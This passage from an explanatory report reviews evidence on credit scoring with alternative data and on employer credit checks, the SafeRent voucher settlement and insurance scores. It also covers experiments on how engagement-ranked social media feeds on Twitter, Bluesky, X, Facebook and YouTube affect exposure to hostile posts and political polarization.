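Lenders can try to score people with little credit history by using alternative data, which comes from outside the usual credit record and includes bank transactions and mobile phone use. Some evidence suggests that this widens access. In 2019 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, published results from tests that the online lender Upstart had run on its own model, which also used applicants' education and employment history. Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model, at average interest rates 16% lower.

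*Risk, Data, Alignment* (2026), a study of credit scoring in Kenya, reports that people in the industry repeatedly claimed more alternative data would reduce fraud, raise profits and extend credit to excluded groups. The researchers found that companies sometimes obtained this data by questionable means, and that staff relied on their own judgement of local habits to interpret it. Combining this data with fixed personal details such as age and gender created more room for bias.

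New data can also help some members of a group and hurt others. Someone whose bank account shows steady rent payments may get her first loan, while a neighbour with irregular wages may look riskier than when lenders knew nothing about either. In the earlier example, raising group B's reliability from 0.5 to 0.8 would increase its pass rate from 8% to 13% with the strict cut-off, but reduce it from 92% to 87% with the lenient one.

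### Credit records in hiring

Credit records were designed to help lenders, but employers, landlords and insurers also use them. If someone loses a job because of a missed payment, the next payment becomes harder to make. Lawmakers have worried that this creates a poverty trap, and eleven US states had restricted employers' credit checks by April 2017.

*The Labor Market Effects of Credit Market Information* (Bos, Breza and Liberman, 2018) found evidence of such a trap in Sweden. A policy change altered how long missed payments stayed on credit reports, so similar people carried a bad mark for different lengths of time. One more year with the mark reduced employment by 3 percentage points and annual earnings by about $1,000. Credit fell by only about a quarter as much as earnings, so a record made for lenders did more harm in the labour market than in the credit market.

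In Sweden, employers can see whether someone has a recorded non-payment, but not the more detailed information available to banks. Bos and colleagues used this difference to study who was harmed, and found suggestive evidence that it was the more creditworthy people among those who had defaulted. Banks could tell that these people were now good risks, but employers saw the same mark on their records as on any other defaulter's.

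*Bad credit, no problem?*, an American study by Will Dobbie and co-authors, found no change in people's employment or earnings when a bankruptcy was removed from their credit reports. The study compared two kinds of personal bankruptcy. Credit bureaus remove the record of a Chapter 13 bankruptcy, in which the debtor follows a repayment plan, after seven years. They keep the record of a Chapter 7 bankruptcy, which usually cancels debts more quickly, for ten. When the Chapter 13 record disappeared, people's credit limits rose sharply and they borrowed more on credit cards and mortgages. The employment and earnings results came from tax records and were precise enough to rule out a large effect.

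Dobbie and co-authors explain that credit reports are the main information lenders use, while employers have many other ways to judge an applicant. The age of the record may also matter, since an employer may care little about a seven-year-old bankruptcy but more about a recent missed payment. The Swedish mark disappears after three years unless the person defaults again. The two results are therefore compatible, and they suggest that the harm varies greatly with what employers can see.

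The effects of banning employer credit checks are harder to predict. In *Who Benefits from Bans on Employer Credit Checks?*, Friedberg, Hynes and Pattison (2021) used differences in when states passed their bans to study unemployed people who had recently had trouble paying their expenses, the group most likely to benefit. The bans raised the rate at which these people found jobs by about 28%, and those who found work kept it for longer.

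Bartik and Nelson (2025), in *Deleting a Signal*, found that the bans on pre-employment credit screening hurt Black job-seekers, many of whom supporters had expected to benefit. The bans reduced Black job-seekers' job-finding rate by 3 percentage points. They also increased involuntary job losses among newly hired Black workers by 4 points, which suggests that employers were choosing less suitable people. According to an earlier abstract, quoted in Public Citizen's *The racial effects of pre-employment credit screening*, the study used a national household survey and state unemployment-insurance records to make comparisons across the places, times and jobs covered by the bans.

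The explanation again involves noise, this time in the alternatives to the credit report. Bartik and Nelson estimate that interviews and other screening tools are less precise for Black applicants, so a credit report helped those with good records prove themselves. A report can therefore help a group whose average record is worse, if it is more informative than what employers would otherwise use. Blattner and Nelson found something similar in mortgages, where relying on the credit score alone would have increased wrongful refusals of minority and low-income applicants relative to others.

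*No More Credit Score*, by Ballance, Clifford and Shoag, examines how employers responded to a ban on employer credit checks. They asked more often for other evidence in job advertisements, such as education and experience. Employment rose in neighbourhoods with the lowest credit scores, especially in better-paid jobs and in government. The changes were relatively worse for people with middling-to-low scores, for people under 22, who have had little time to gain experience, and for Black workers.

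These results are compatible because a ban helps people with very bad credit records by hiding those records, but harms people who had a decent credit record and little else to show employers. Black job-seekers are in both groups, so a ban can help some of them while lowering their average chance of finding work.

### SafeRent and housing vouchers

Landlords also buy scores. SafeRent Solutions, an American company, scored rental applicants and sent landlords a report. In a Massachusetts lawsuit, Mary Louis and Monica Douglas represented rejected applicants who used housing vouchers, a public subsidy that pays part of a tenant's rent.

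Cohen Milstein, a law firm that represented the applicants, says that public housing authorities pay, on average, more than 73% of a voucher holder's rent directly to the landlord. If the rent is $1,600 a month, the tenant would pay about $430. SafeRent's formula did not count the voucher payment, and landlords could not adjust the score to include it. The applicants argued that the score shut out Black and Hispanic voucher holders in particular.

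The proxy was also a poor match for what landlords wanted to know. A lawyer at the National Consumer Law Center told eWeek that such scores rely on data designed to predict whether people will repay credit, not whether they will pay rent. Someone short of money may leave a credit card bill unpaid so she can pay rent and keep her home.

SafeRent argued that it should not be liable because landlords made the final decision, as ABC News' *Class action lawsuit on AI-related discrimination reaches final settlement* reports. The Justice Department supported the applicants' argument that the company could be held responsible because its score affected access to housing. In July 2023 the judge allowed most of the case to go ahead. The judge held that fair-housing law applied to the screening company, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *Louis et al v. Saferent Solutions, LLC et al*.

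The parties settled for $2.275 million, and the court gave final approval on 20 November 2024. No trial established whether the score discriminated. Bloomberg Law's *SafeRent’s $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024) reports that, for the next five years, landlords who ask for a SafeRent Score must certify that the applicant does not currently receive a publicly funded voucher. SafeRent must also have any new screening score validated by an outside body that the applicants' side agrees to, as Fortune (2024) reports.

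These terms remove the score from decisions about voucher holders, where it ignored the voucher that pays most of the rent. They do not give landlords a better way to judge these applicants, so the research on credit-check bans is a reason to find out what landlords use instead. Calling an applicant's previous landlord may tell them more than the score could, but relying on a first impression may not.

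### Insurance prices

Many American insurers use credit records to price car and home insurance. Their scores predict insurance claims instead of missed payments, but are based on the same files. A driver who has never had an accident can therefore pay more because she fell behind on a credit card.

In 2007 the Federal Trade Commission found that credit-based insurance scores predict car insurance claims. Using them raised the average predicted risk of Black customers by 10% and of Hispanic customers by 4.2%. Most of the increase remained when the researchers controlled for race, so only a small part came from the scores acting as a proxy for race. These findings give insurers a good reason to keep the scores, but they do not show why people with poor credit make more claims, or whether higher premiums make it harder for them to pay their other bills. California, Hawaii and Massachusetts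 do not let car insurers use credit scores, so moving out of one of these states may raise the premium of a driver who has missed a few payments.

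## What engagement ranking puts in front of people

People follow accounts that make them angry, so someone whose feed is full of angry posts may have chosen them. Later studies that Milli and colleagues cite found that YouTube viewers often reached extreme channels through their own subscriptions and links from other sites, although critics had long argued that the site's recommendations led viewers to ever more extreme videos. To measure what engagement ranking adds, researchers need to compare what users see with what the same kind of user would have seen without it. Experiments on Twitter, Bluesky and a large Indian platform have made that comparison.

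### Twitter's ranked feed and a chronological one

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users. Each installed a browser extension that hid the page while it collected the first ten tweets of their ranked feed. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then answered questions about each tweet, with the two feeds mixed in random order.

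The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

| Users' answers about the tweets | Difference in the ranked feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader, political tweets | +0.37 |
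| Hostility towards political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Wanting to see tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

The ranked tweets led users to report slightly more of every emotion the survey covered, including happiness, but anger stood out. The researchers had expected the tweets to make users happier and less angry, since a platform wants people to come back. The results were similar when GPT-4 labelled the same tweets for tone and hostility, so the findings do not depend only on how users read their political opponents.

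The participants were younger than Twitter users in a national election survey, and 56% of them were Democrats, compared with 43% in that survey. They also had to consider every tweet, whereas people normally scroll past most of them. The chronological feed is an imperfect baseline because users tend to follow accounts that the ranked feed has shown them, and people may learn to write the kind of tweets it promotes. Both would make the chronological feed more like the ranked one, and the comparison would then understate the effect of ranking.

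### Three feeds on Bluesky

Milli and colleagues could observe Twitter's ranking but not change it. Bluesky, a smaller social network, lets outside developers build feeds for its users. Brady, Doyle and colleagues (2026), in *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, used this to run an eight-week experiment around the US presidential election of 2024. They recruited 2,000 active users who identified as Democrats or Republicans, and 1,475 completed the study. Each participant got one of three feeds at random:

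- an engagement feed, which the researchers modelled on those of the large platforms
- a chronological feed
- a "diversified extremity" feed, which started from engaging posts but reduced the influence of extreme users

The engagement feed contained more political, moralised and toxic posts than the chronological one. Toxic posts are those rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. Moral outrage and political content increased most, by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, according to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), from the university's business school, gives 57.3% for political posts alone after the election, so the 80% figure probably describes outrage. Just under a quarter of all Bluesky posts were political.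 If a chronological feed had that share, a 57% increase would bring it to nearly 40%.

Compared with participants who had the chronological feed, those with the engagement feed thought their network disliked the other party more, especially after the election. But they also thought other users were less tolerant of toxic political posts. Their estimates of that tolerance were about 5 points lower on a 100-point scale, and were too low compared with what participants themselves said. Brady suggests that toxic posts often draw visible criticism, which makes them look less acceptable.

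Participants greatly overestimated how common toxic posts were, whichever feed they had. Before the election, those with the chronological feed overestimated the share by about 33 percentage points, compared with about 29 points for those with the engagement feed, who were seeing more toxic posts. Most of this misperception must have had causes other than the ranking.

Participants' posting, liking, sharing and login frequency did not change significantly. This is weak evidence about use, because the researchers required everyone to log in twice a day and to post or react at least three times a week. Participants also reacted to toxic posts so rarely that the standard statistical model did not work properly, which makes small changes hard to detect. Bluesky's users lean left, and the engagement feed was the researchers' imitation of a commercial one, so the percentages may not apply to X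 or Facebook.

### How the diversified feed works

The diversified feed changed the ranking of political and social posts only, and still ranked all other posts by predicted engagement. It raised posts likely to be constructive and lowered posts likely to be toxic, along with posts by "superposters". Superposters were users who posted more than five times in 24 hours, roughly the most active 1%. The count restarted each day, so the penalty applied to people who dominated a conversation for a day, not to those who returned to the same subject every day.

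A pilot version, without the superposter penalty, shows how gentle such a correction can be. Let *T* be the probability that a reader would call a post toxic and *C* the probability that a reader would call it constructive. The score was:

score = ln(likes) × (0.965 × *T* + 1.02 × *C*) / (*T* + *C*)

One of the researchers' examples of a toxic post had a *T* of 0.82 and a *C* of 0.15, so the formula multiplies the logarithm of its likes by 0.97. For a constructive example, with a *T* of 0.015 and a *C* of 0.74, the multiplier is 1.02. If the toxic post had 1,000 likes, the constructive one would need about 735 to match its score. In the pilot, the formula reduced the share of toxic posts among the top 250 from 4.3% to 2.8%, close to the 2.9% among all posts. The difference is only three or four posts, so the main experiment is much better evidence.

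In the main experiment, the diversified feed showed people less toxic and outraged content than the engagement feed. People with the diversified feed also judged more accurately how acceptable other users found toxic posts, and after the election they reported enjoying Bluesky more. Enjoyment was an exploratory measure, so that result needs repeating before a platform relies on it.

The ranking formula directly penalised toxic political posts, although Kellogg Insight reports that nobody had told the algorithm to moderate content and attributes the change in content to reducing the reach of extreme accounts. In the paper's published peer reviews, one referee objected that such a feed would reduce divisive content almost mechanically. The researchers replied that moral and emotional posts need not be toxic, citing shame-filled apologies and calls to collective action. This is a fair answer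 for moral and emotional content, but the drop in toxic posts still follows partly from the penalty. Because the feed combined three changes, the experiment also cannot separate the effect of limiting superposters from that of the toxicity penalty.

Although its formula favoured constructive posts, the feed showed slightly fewer of them than the engagement feed did. Superposters wrote more toxic posts than other users but also more constructive ones, so limiting superposters removed some of both. About a tenth of the posts that the software classed as constructive also expressed outrage. These were typically reasoned arguments with an angry sentence attached, and the engagement feed promoted them.

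### A few users supply most of the signal

An engagement ranker learns from reactions, and some people react far more than others. Suppose a network has 1,000 users. In a week, 950 of them like one post each and the other 50 like 100 posts each. The 50 heavy users supply 5,000 of the 5,950 likes, or 84%. If half of the heavy users' likes go to hostile posts, compared with 2% of everyone else's, hostile posts receive 42% of all likes, even though they make up only 4.4% of the average user's likes.

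Personalised predictions could correct for this by showing hostile posts only to the people who like them, but users who seldom react give the ranker little to learn from. Popularity also often decides which posts the ranker considers. Brady and colleagues' engagement feed took the posts with the most engagement on Bluesky over the past day and week, then chose those most similar to what each user had liked before. A user who seldom reacts could therefore get a personalised selection of posts that heavy users had made popular.

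The Bluesky results fit this explanation. Brady and colleagues compared posts from accounts that participants followed with posts from outside their networks, which reached participants because of their popularity on the platform. The outside posts were more toxic in every week of the study. At the peak, 15.8% of them were toxic, compared with 10.0% of posts from followed accounts. Twitter has publicly described its own system as drawing equally on the two sources. The outside posts may therefore account for some of the anger that Milli and colleagues found, since the chronological feed in their study contained only posts from followed accounts.

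Kellogg Insight reports that hardly anyone in the study engaged with the divisive content. If such posts still rise in the ranking, their engagement must come from a minority of users. The study does not establish what share of total engagement that minority supplies.

### Random posts for a million people

Kalra (2024), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, tested a far more drastic change on a platform similar to TikTok, with nearly 200 million users in India. For one million randomly chosen users, the platform replaced the personalised feed with posts picked at random. Another four million kept the usual feed for comparison. Kalra counted a post as toxic if it was political and the same kind of software Brady's team used rated it abusive. Such posts attacked India's Muslim minority.

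In the first month, users with random feeds viewed 27% fewer toxic posts and shared 20% fewer. They also spent 35% less time on the platform, or about five minutes less a day. Part of the fall in toxic views came from people viewing fewer posts overall. Users with normal feeds saw an average of 247 posts in the month, and those with random feeds saw 35 (14%) fewer. On these averages, the toxic share of what people saw fell by only about 15%.

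Users who had seen the most toxic posts before the experiment accounted for most of the change. A random feed gives everyone the same mix, so it removes the most toxic content from the feeds that had the most. These users shared 34% fewer toxic posts, but they were also likely to leave the platform, and in a later survey they reported spending more time on other platforms. Across all users with random feeds, the rate of sharing the toxic posts they did see rose by 18%. Kalra found that users looked for the content the feed no longer gave them, and estimated that a 1% cut in exposure to toxic posts reduces sharing of them by only 0.16%.

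The trial's size and random assignment make the averages precise, and because the platform enrolled users under its ordinary terms of service, the sample did not depend on volunteers. Random delivery is a poor guide to what would be lost under a milder remedy. It removes the cookery videos and film songs a user enjoys along with the hateful posts, so the 35% reflects the loss of all personalisation. Because the trial affected only 0.5% of users, video makers also had no reason to change what they produced.

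In the Indian results, some of the people who saw hateful posts wanted them, and the ranking had identified those people correctly. This complicates the account of a small group imposing its tastes on everyone else. An engagement ranker can increase exposure to hostility both by showing it to people who seek it out and by showing it to others because the first group reacted to it. Reducing the weight given to very active users addresses only the second effect.

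### Clicking and wanting

Platforms can defend engagement ranking by saying that it gives people what they choose. Economists call this revealed preference, which means inferring what people want from what they do. Substantial evidence supports this defence. Users in Kalra's study stayed longer with the personalised feed, and in Twitter's internal experiments the ranked feed increased the time people spent on the site. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment on X in which the ranked feed also increased engagement, while shifting political opinion in a conservative direction.

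Milli and colleagues measured stated preference by asking users, for each tweet they had rated, whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Users slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, which supports the defence of engagement ranking, but they liked the ranked feed's political tweets less than the chronological feed's. Replies may explain part of the difference, since the ranking counts even angry replies as engagement, and someone who replies to an insulting tweet to correct it might rather not have seen it.

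Survey answers can mislead because people may deny liking content they regularly view. A stronger test is to remove hostile posts and see whether people use the platform less. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), changing the position of such posts had no statistically significant effect on the usual engagement measures. Together with the enjoyment scores from Bluesky, that result suggests that a platform could show fewer hostile political posts without losing many users. However, Kalra's findings on the heaviest viewers of hateful content suggest that the users it did lose might be the most active ones. Those users' preferences also can't settle whether the platform should show them such content, since much of the harm falls on the people the posts attack.

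Milli and colleagues also tested a feed ranked by users' stated preferences. They took the roughly twenty tweets each user had rated, scored them 1 for wanted, 0 for indifferent and −1 for unwanted, and kept the top ten. This selection was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's. But almost all of the reduction came from dropping tweets by the user's political opponents and tweets that attacked the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as before. Ranking by stated preferences may therefore make a feed calmer but more one-sided.

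The tilt toward users' own side may partly reflect the small choice of tweets, half of which Twitter's engagement ranking had picked. Users might have welcomed civil tweets from opponents if there had been more of them. The researchers also tried putting tweets without hostility first when a user had rated several equally, instead of choosing among them at random. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing users more from their own side. A platform would need to collect far more ratings to do the same, since it normally has millions of clicks but very few answers about whether people were glad to have seen a post.

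## Whether ranked feeds change political attitudes

People who see more hostile posts in their feeds may dislike the posts without becoming angrier in general or thinking worse of the other party. Milli and colleagues found that Twitter users felt slightly worse about their political opponents straight after reading ranked tweets, but said it was unclear whether such effects last.

Researchers test whether ranked feeds change political attitudes by altering people's feeds for a while and then asking them about politics. They most often measure affective polarization, which is dislike of the opposing party's supporters rather than disagreement on policy. A common measure is the feeling thermometer, on which people rate the other side from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm).

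### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

The largest set of experiments took place around the 2020 US presidential election, when Meta worked with outside academics. In one of these experiments, described in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave randomly chosen volunteers a chronological feed from 24 September to 23 December. According to Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, these people spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram. On Facebook, the share of uncivil posts in their feeds fell by almost half, while the share from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds. Their feelings about the other party, policy views, political knowledge and turnout did not detectably change.

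*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of echo chambers, in which people hear mostly from those who agree with them. Over the same three months, Facebook lowered the ranking of posts from friends, pages and groups that shared a participant's political leaning. Like-minded sources supplied 53.7% of the posts in ordinary feeds and 36.2% in the altered ones. Most of the freed space went to sources with no clear leaning, not to political opponents. The 23,377 participants showed no measurable change on any of eight sets of attitudes, including affective polarization and belief in false claims. Those with the altered feed were more likely to react to the like-minded posts they still saw.

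Other experiments in the project hid reshared posts, had people deactivate their accounts for six weeks, or removed political advertisements for six weeks, as *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* describes. None detectably changed polarization, though hiding reshares slightly reduced people's knowledge of the news. UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) discusses a later paper from the project, in which removing untrustworthy sources did not measurably shift beliefs either. The commentary warns that platforms may use this result to clear themselves of blame.

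Affective polarization did not detectably change in the three experiments that altered Facebook's feed. The economist Tom Cunningham (2023) points out that the estimated effects were all below 0.03 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about the same size.

### Objections to the timing and setting

Facebook's ordinary ranking changed during the experiments. Around the election, Meta made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes, many of them to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. A leaked congressional memo describes twelve of them. According to Tech Policy Press' *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures*, some reduced a post's distribution by the software's estimated probability that it was hate speech or incitement, so a post rated 80% likely to be hate speech would lose 80% of its distribution.

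Guess and colleagues reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Using separate Meta data, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% after the election. If the emergency changes had applied throughout the experiment and accounted for that whole fall, the share of untrustworthy content would have been only about 22% lower in the normal ranked feed than in the chronological one. The changes covered at most 51 of the 91 days, so the correction should be smaller, though a surge of election rumours may have hidden part of the changes' effect.

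This objection mainly concerns exposure, but it also matters for attitudes. The experiment compared chronological feeds with an unusually well-policed ranked feed, which would have made any harm from the ordinary ranked feed harder to see. The objection is weaker for Nyhan's experiment, because both groups had a ranked feed. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said that the researchers had not widely discussed the algorithm changes, according to Courthouse News. He had earlier called the studies rigorous but criticised Meta's influence over their agenda.

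Frances Haugen, the former Facebook product manager who disclosed internal documents in 2021, raised a different objection in Stars and Stripes (2023). She argued that by the autumn of 2020, thousands of users had already joined enormous groups whose posts would flood a chronological feed. If ranking had helped draw users into those groups, switching it off would not remove them.

### Turning X's ranking on and off

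In 2023 X let users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed, so Gauthier and colleagues could test something like Haugen's argument without the company's help. Their main sample was 4,965 American users, about a quarter of whom already had the chronological feed. The researchers paid each person to use one of the two feeds, chosen at random, for about seven weeks that summer. This let them test the effect of switching the ranking on separately from the effect of switching it off.

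The table shows how people who switched differed from those who started with the same feed and kept it, in percentage points.

| Opinion or behaviour | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
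| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Only the differences in the first column are statistically significant. Across all the questions on policy and current events combined, switching the ranking on moved opinion 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the shift. Neither switch significantly changed affective polarization or which party people identified with.

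Switching the ranked feed off had no detectable effect in a comparison of 3,759 people, while switching it on had one in a comparison of only 1,206, so a small sample does not explain the difference. Gauthier and colleagues propose that ranking changes whom people follow. X's ranked feed contained more conservative posts than the chronological one, and people who switched it on began to follow more conservative activists. If these people then viewed a chronological feed, the share of posts from conservative accounts would be 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched. A user who turns the ranking off would therefore keep seeing much of what it introduced. If Facebook's ranking worked in the same way, the 2020 experiments came too late to find its effect, because they only switched it off.

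The explanation is plausible but incomplete. More people shifted their opinions than began following conservative accounts, so at face value, seeing the ranked posts must also have affected opinions directly. The two comparisons also involve different kinds of people, since users who had chosen the chronological feed were older, more educated and more interested in news. The contrast remained after adjusting for such differences, but people who make a point of choosing their own feed may also respond differently to a new one. A better test would switch the ranking on for new users and later switch it off for some of them. The shift towards conservative views was also found only on X in 2023 and may not occur on another platform or under another owner.

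### Moving hostile posts up or down

Switching between ranked and chronological feeds changes thousands of posts at once. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues instead moved only posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic views. *Science* published the experiment in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity*, which found no significant change in engagement.

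The 1,256 participants were Democrats and Republicans who used X in the summer of 2024. A browser extension sent their feeds to a language model, which checked political posts for eight attitudes, including partisan animosity, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts that expressed at least four of them counted as hostile and made up 10.6% of what participants saw. The extension changed nothing for the first three days. For the next week, it moved hostile posts far down some participants' feeds and added them to others'. Each of these two groups had its own control group.

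People who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party's supporters 2.1 points warmer on the 100-point thermometer, and those who saw more rated them 2.5 points colder. Both estimates are imprecise (95% confidence intervals of about 0.2 to 4.1 points and 0.2 to 4.8), but they are convincing together because they come from two separate experiments with effects in opposite directions. About three-quarters of participants didn't notice the extension affecting their feeds, so few participants are likely to have guessed what answer the researchers wanted.

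Piccardi and colleagues compare these shifts to about three years of change in American feelings towards the other party. That comparison indicates how large the shifts were, but not whether they lasted, since the final survey came only a day after the experiment. When people answered questions inside the feed, their anger and sadness had changed by about 4 to 5 points, but these changes no longer appeared in the final survey. The participants also used X on computers, and the researchers excluded people whose feeds contained little politics.

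Adding posts may have had a larger effect per post than moving them down. The extension moved down an average of 85 posts per person per day in one experiment and added only 11 in the other, yet the shifts were about equal. People would probably never have scrolled to many of the 85, so the difference is smaller than it looks. Nyhan and colleagues had also raised the possibility that increasing exposure has a stronger effect than reducing it, since their own study only reduced like-minded content, for ethical reasons.

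### Filter bubbles and rabbit holes in video

Critics have argued that YouTube's recommendations create a filter bubble by offering viewers more of what they already agree with. A separate criticism, which the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci made in 2018, is that the recommendations lead viewers down a "rabbit hole" to steadily more extreme videos.

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, ran four experiments on an imitation of YouTube with 8,883 participants. In the first three, each person watched a starting video about gun control or the minimum wage, then repeatedly chose from four recommendations taken from YouTube's own network. Some people were offered two videos on the same side as the one they had just watched and two on the other side, while the rest were offered three and one. Sessions lasted 23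 minutes on average.

The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Conservatives who received them chose 12 percentage points fewer liberal videos, and liberals chose 6 points more, but their opinions mostly stayed the same. The exceptions came from one of the minimum-wage experiments, where slanted recommendations made conservatives more conservative by 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, and moderates who had started with a conservative video moved by 0.05.

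To test the rabbit hole effect, the researchers showed people fixed sequences of minimum-wage videos that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level. The sequences that became more extreme had no additional effect. Which side the videos took did affect moderates, so the experiment could detect persuasion. The researchers had to construct the increasingly extreme sequences because the recommendations they collected from YouTube did not become more extreme. Extreme videos tended to lead to slightly more moderate ones.

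Studies of YouTube itself partly agree. In one, automated accounts copied real people's viewing histories and then followed the recommendations. Brown (2024), in *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content*, quotes Manoel Ribeiro, a co-author of the study, as saying that randomly following the algorithm would probably lead to less radical viewing than people's own choices. Liu and colleagues describe another audit with automated accounts, which found that YouTube directed right-wing users to extreme content, though the videos became only slightly more extreme along the way. They also describe an experiment with more than 2,000 frequent viewers, in which steering recommendations towards balanced news led people to watch more of it but did not detectably change their attitudes.

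These findings are strong evidence against the claim that YouTube's recommendations quickly radicalise ordinary viewers. They are much weaker evidence about the effects of years of viewing, or about the effects on a small number of susceptible people. YouTube also changed its recommendations in 2019, so the critics may have been right about the earlier system.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Platform and length | What the researchers changed | Result |
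|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram, 3 months | Ranked feed to chronological | No detectable change in attitudes |
| Nyhan and colleagues | Facebook, 3 months | One-third less like-minded content | No detectable change in attitudes |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X, 7 weeks | Chronological feed to ranked, or the reverse | Policy views moved only when ranking went on; no change in affective polarization |
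| Piccardi and colleagues | X, 1 week | Hostile posts moved down or up | Affective polarization fell or rose by about 2 points |
| Liu and colleagues | Imitation of YouTube, about 23 minutes | Slanted or balanced recommendations | Mostly no change in attitudes |

The length of the experiments alone cannot explain the pattern, because a week on X changed feelings that three months on Facebook did not. Sample size cannot explain it either, because the Facebook experiments would very probably have detected effects the size of Piccardi's two-point shifts, which are roughly 0.1 standard deviations. That conversion uses data that Cunningham cites, in which American affective polarization rose from about 25 to 50 points between 1978 and 2020, or 1.08 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is about 23 points.

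The reduction in hostile content differed much more. Nyhan's participants saw about 1.2 fewer uncivil posts a day, out of roughly 260. Piccardi's participants viewed about 158 posts a day, of which around 17 were hostile, and the extension removed 91% of those, or about 15. The two studies defined hostility differently, but the gap is too large for that to explain it. Politics also made up only 6.9% of the median Facebook user's feed, compared with about half of the posts that Gauthier and colleagues collected from X.

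A chronological feed may also have effects that cancel out. On Facebook it reduced incivility but increased untrustworthy content. If less incivility made people warmer towards their opponents and more untrustworthy content made them colder, the average could stay the same. The 2020 results do not establish that this happened, but they show why comparing chronological and ranked feeds is a poor test of whether hostile posts polarise people.

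The choice of outcome also matters. Party loyalties form over many years, but the Trump investigations were new in 2023 and many Americans may not have settled their views on them. This could explain why Gauthier and colleagues found changes in attitudes to current events but not in partisanship. It does not fully explain why they detected no effect on affective polarization, because Piccardi and colleagues changed it within a week on the same platform. The most likely reason for the difference is again how much the feed changed, since X's ordinary ranking alters the mix of posts less sharply than an extension that targets hostility.

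The studies are therefore compatible with the claim that concentrated partisan hostility can make people like the other side less, at least briefly, and that starting to use a ranked feed can shift opinions on current issues. Turning the ranking off, or showing people fewer posts from their own side, appears to do little within a few months.

### Effects on a whole public

Even a perfect experiment that changes individual users' feeds misses how ranking affects what other people say. When researchers give one person a chronological feed, her friends, her newspaper and her member of Congress still use ranked ones. If politicians have learned to write angrier posts because ranking promotes them, those posts reach her in either feed, and on television as well. Milli and colleagues note that the Facebook experiments could not capture changes in what users produce. Liu and colleagues acknowledge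 the same limitation in their own work, where the supply of videos stayed fixed.

A simple model shows the size of the problem. Suppose a person's affective polarization, in standard deviations, is:

polarization = *a* + *b* × (1 if her own feed is ranked, 0 if not) + *c* × (share of the public with ranked feeds)

Here *a* is the level of polarization with no ranking, *b* is the effect of a person's own ranked feed, and *c* is the effect of living among people with ranked feeds. In a small experiment, the share of the public with ranked feeds is nearly the same for both groups, so the term with *c* cancels and the difference between the groups is *b*. Ending ranking for everybody would lower polarization by *b* + *c*. If *b* is 0.02 and *c* is 0.20, the experiment's measured difference is 0.02, while the total effect is 0.22.

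But the experiment would also find 0.02 if *c* were zero. It doesn't measure *c*, so a null result neither rules out a large public effect nor supports one. The direction of that effect is also uncertain. Ranking might make insults seem normal, but in the Bluesky experiment, people with the engagement feed thought others were less tolerant of toxic political posts.

Cunningham guessed that the total effect of social media could be 10 or 20 times what experiments like Facebook's measure. His reasons were that the Facebook experiments changed one person's feed but not those of her friends and family, reduced her exposure to political content by only about 15%, and had run for about six weeks, on average, when participants were surveyed. Multiplying an effect of 0.03 standard deviations by 20 would give 0.6, more than half of the rise in American affective polarization since 1978. However, the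 multiplier is a rough judgement, and it would make no difference if the experimental effect were zero.

Experiments that remove people from a platform come slightly closer to measuring its total effect, though their friends stay on it. A 2018 study that paid people to leave Facebook for a month reported a fall of 0.16 standard deviations in political polarization. Cunningham shows that this effect halves and is no longer statistically significant without a question about how often people had seen news that helped them understand each party's point of view. The study's two measures of affective polarization showed no significant change.

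Comparisons between whole populations do include *c*, because everyone in a country is exposed to its politicians and its news. Cunningham uses them to argue against his own larger estimates. American affective polarization had been rising for about twenty years before social media existed, and from 1996 to 2012 it grew most among the groups least likely to use the internet. It fell in some other countries that adopted the same platforms. Such comparisons cannot separate the effect of ranking from other differences between countries, and they could easily miss a modest effect. But they make it unlikely that social media, ranked or not, caused most of the American increase.

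## Compulsive use and the mental health of young users

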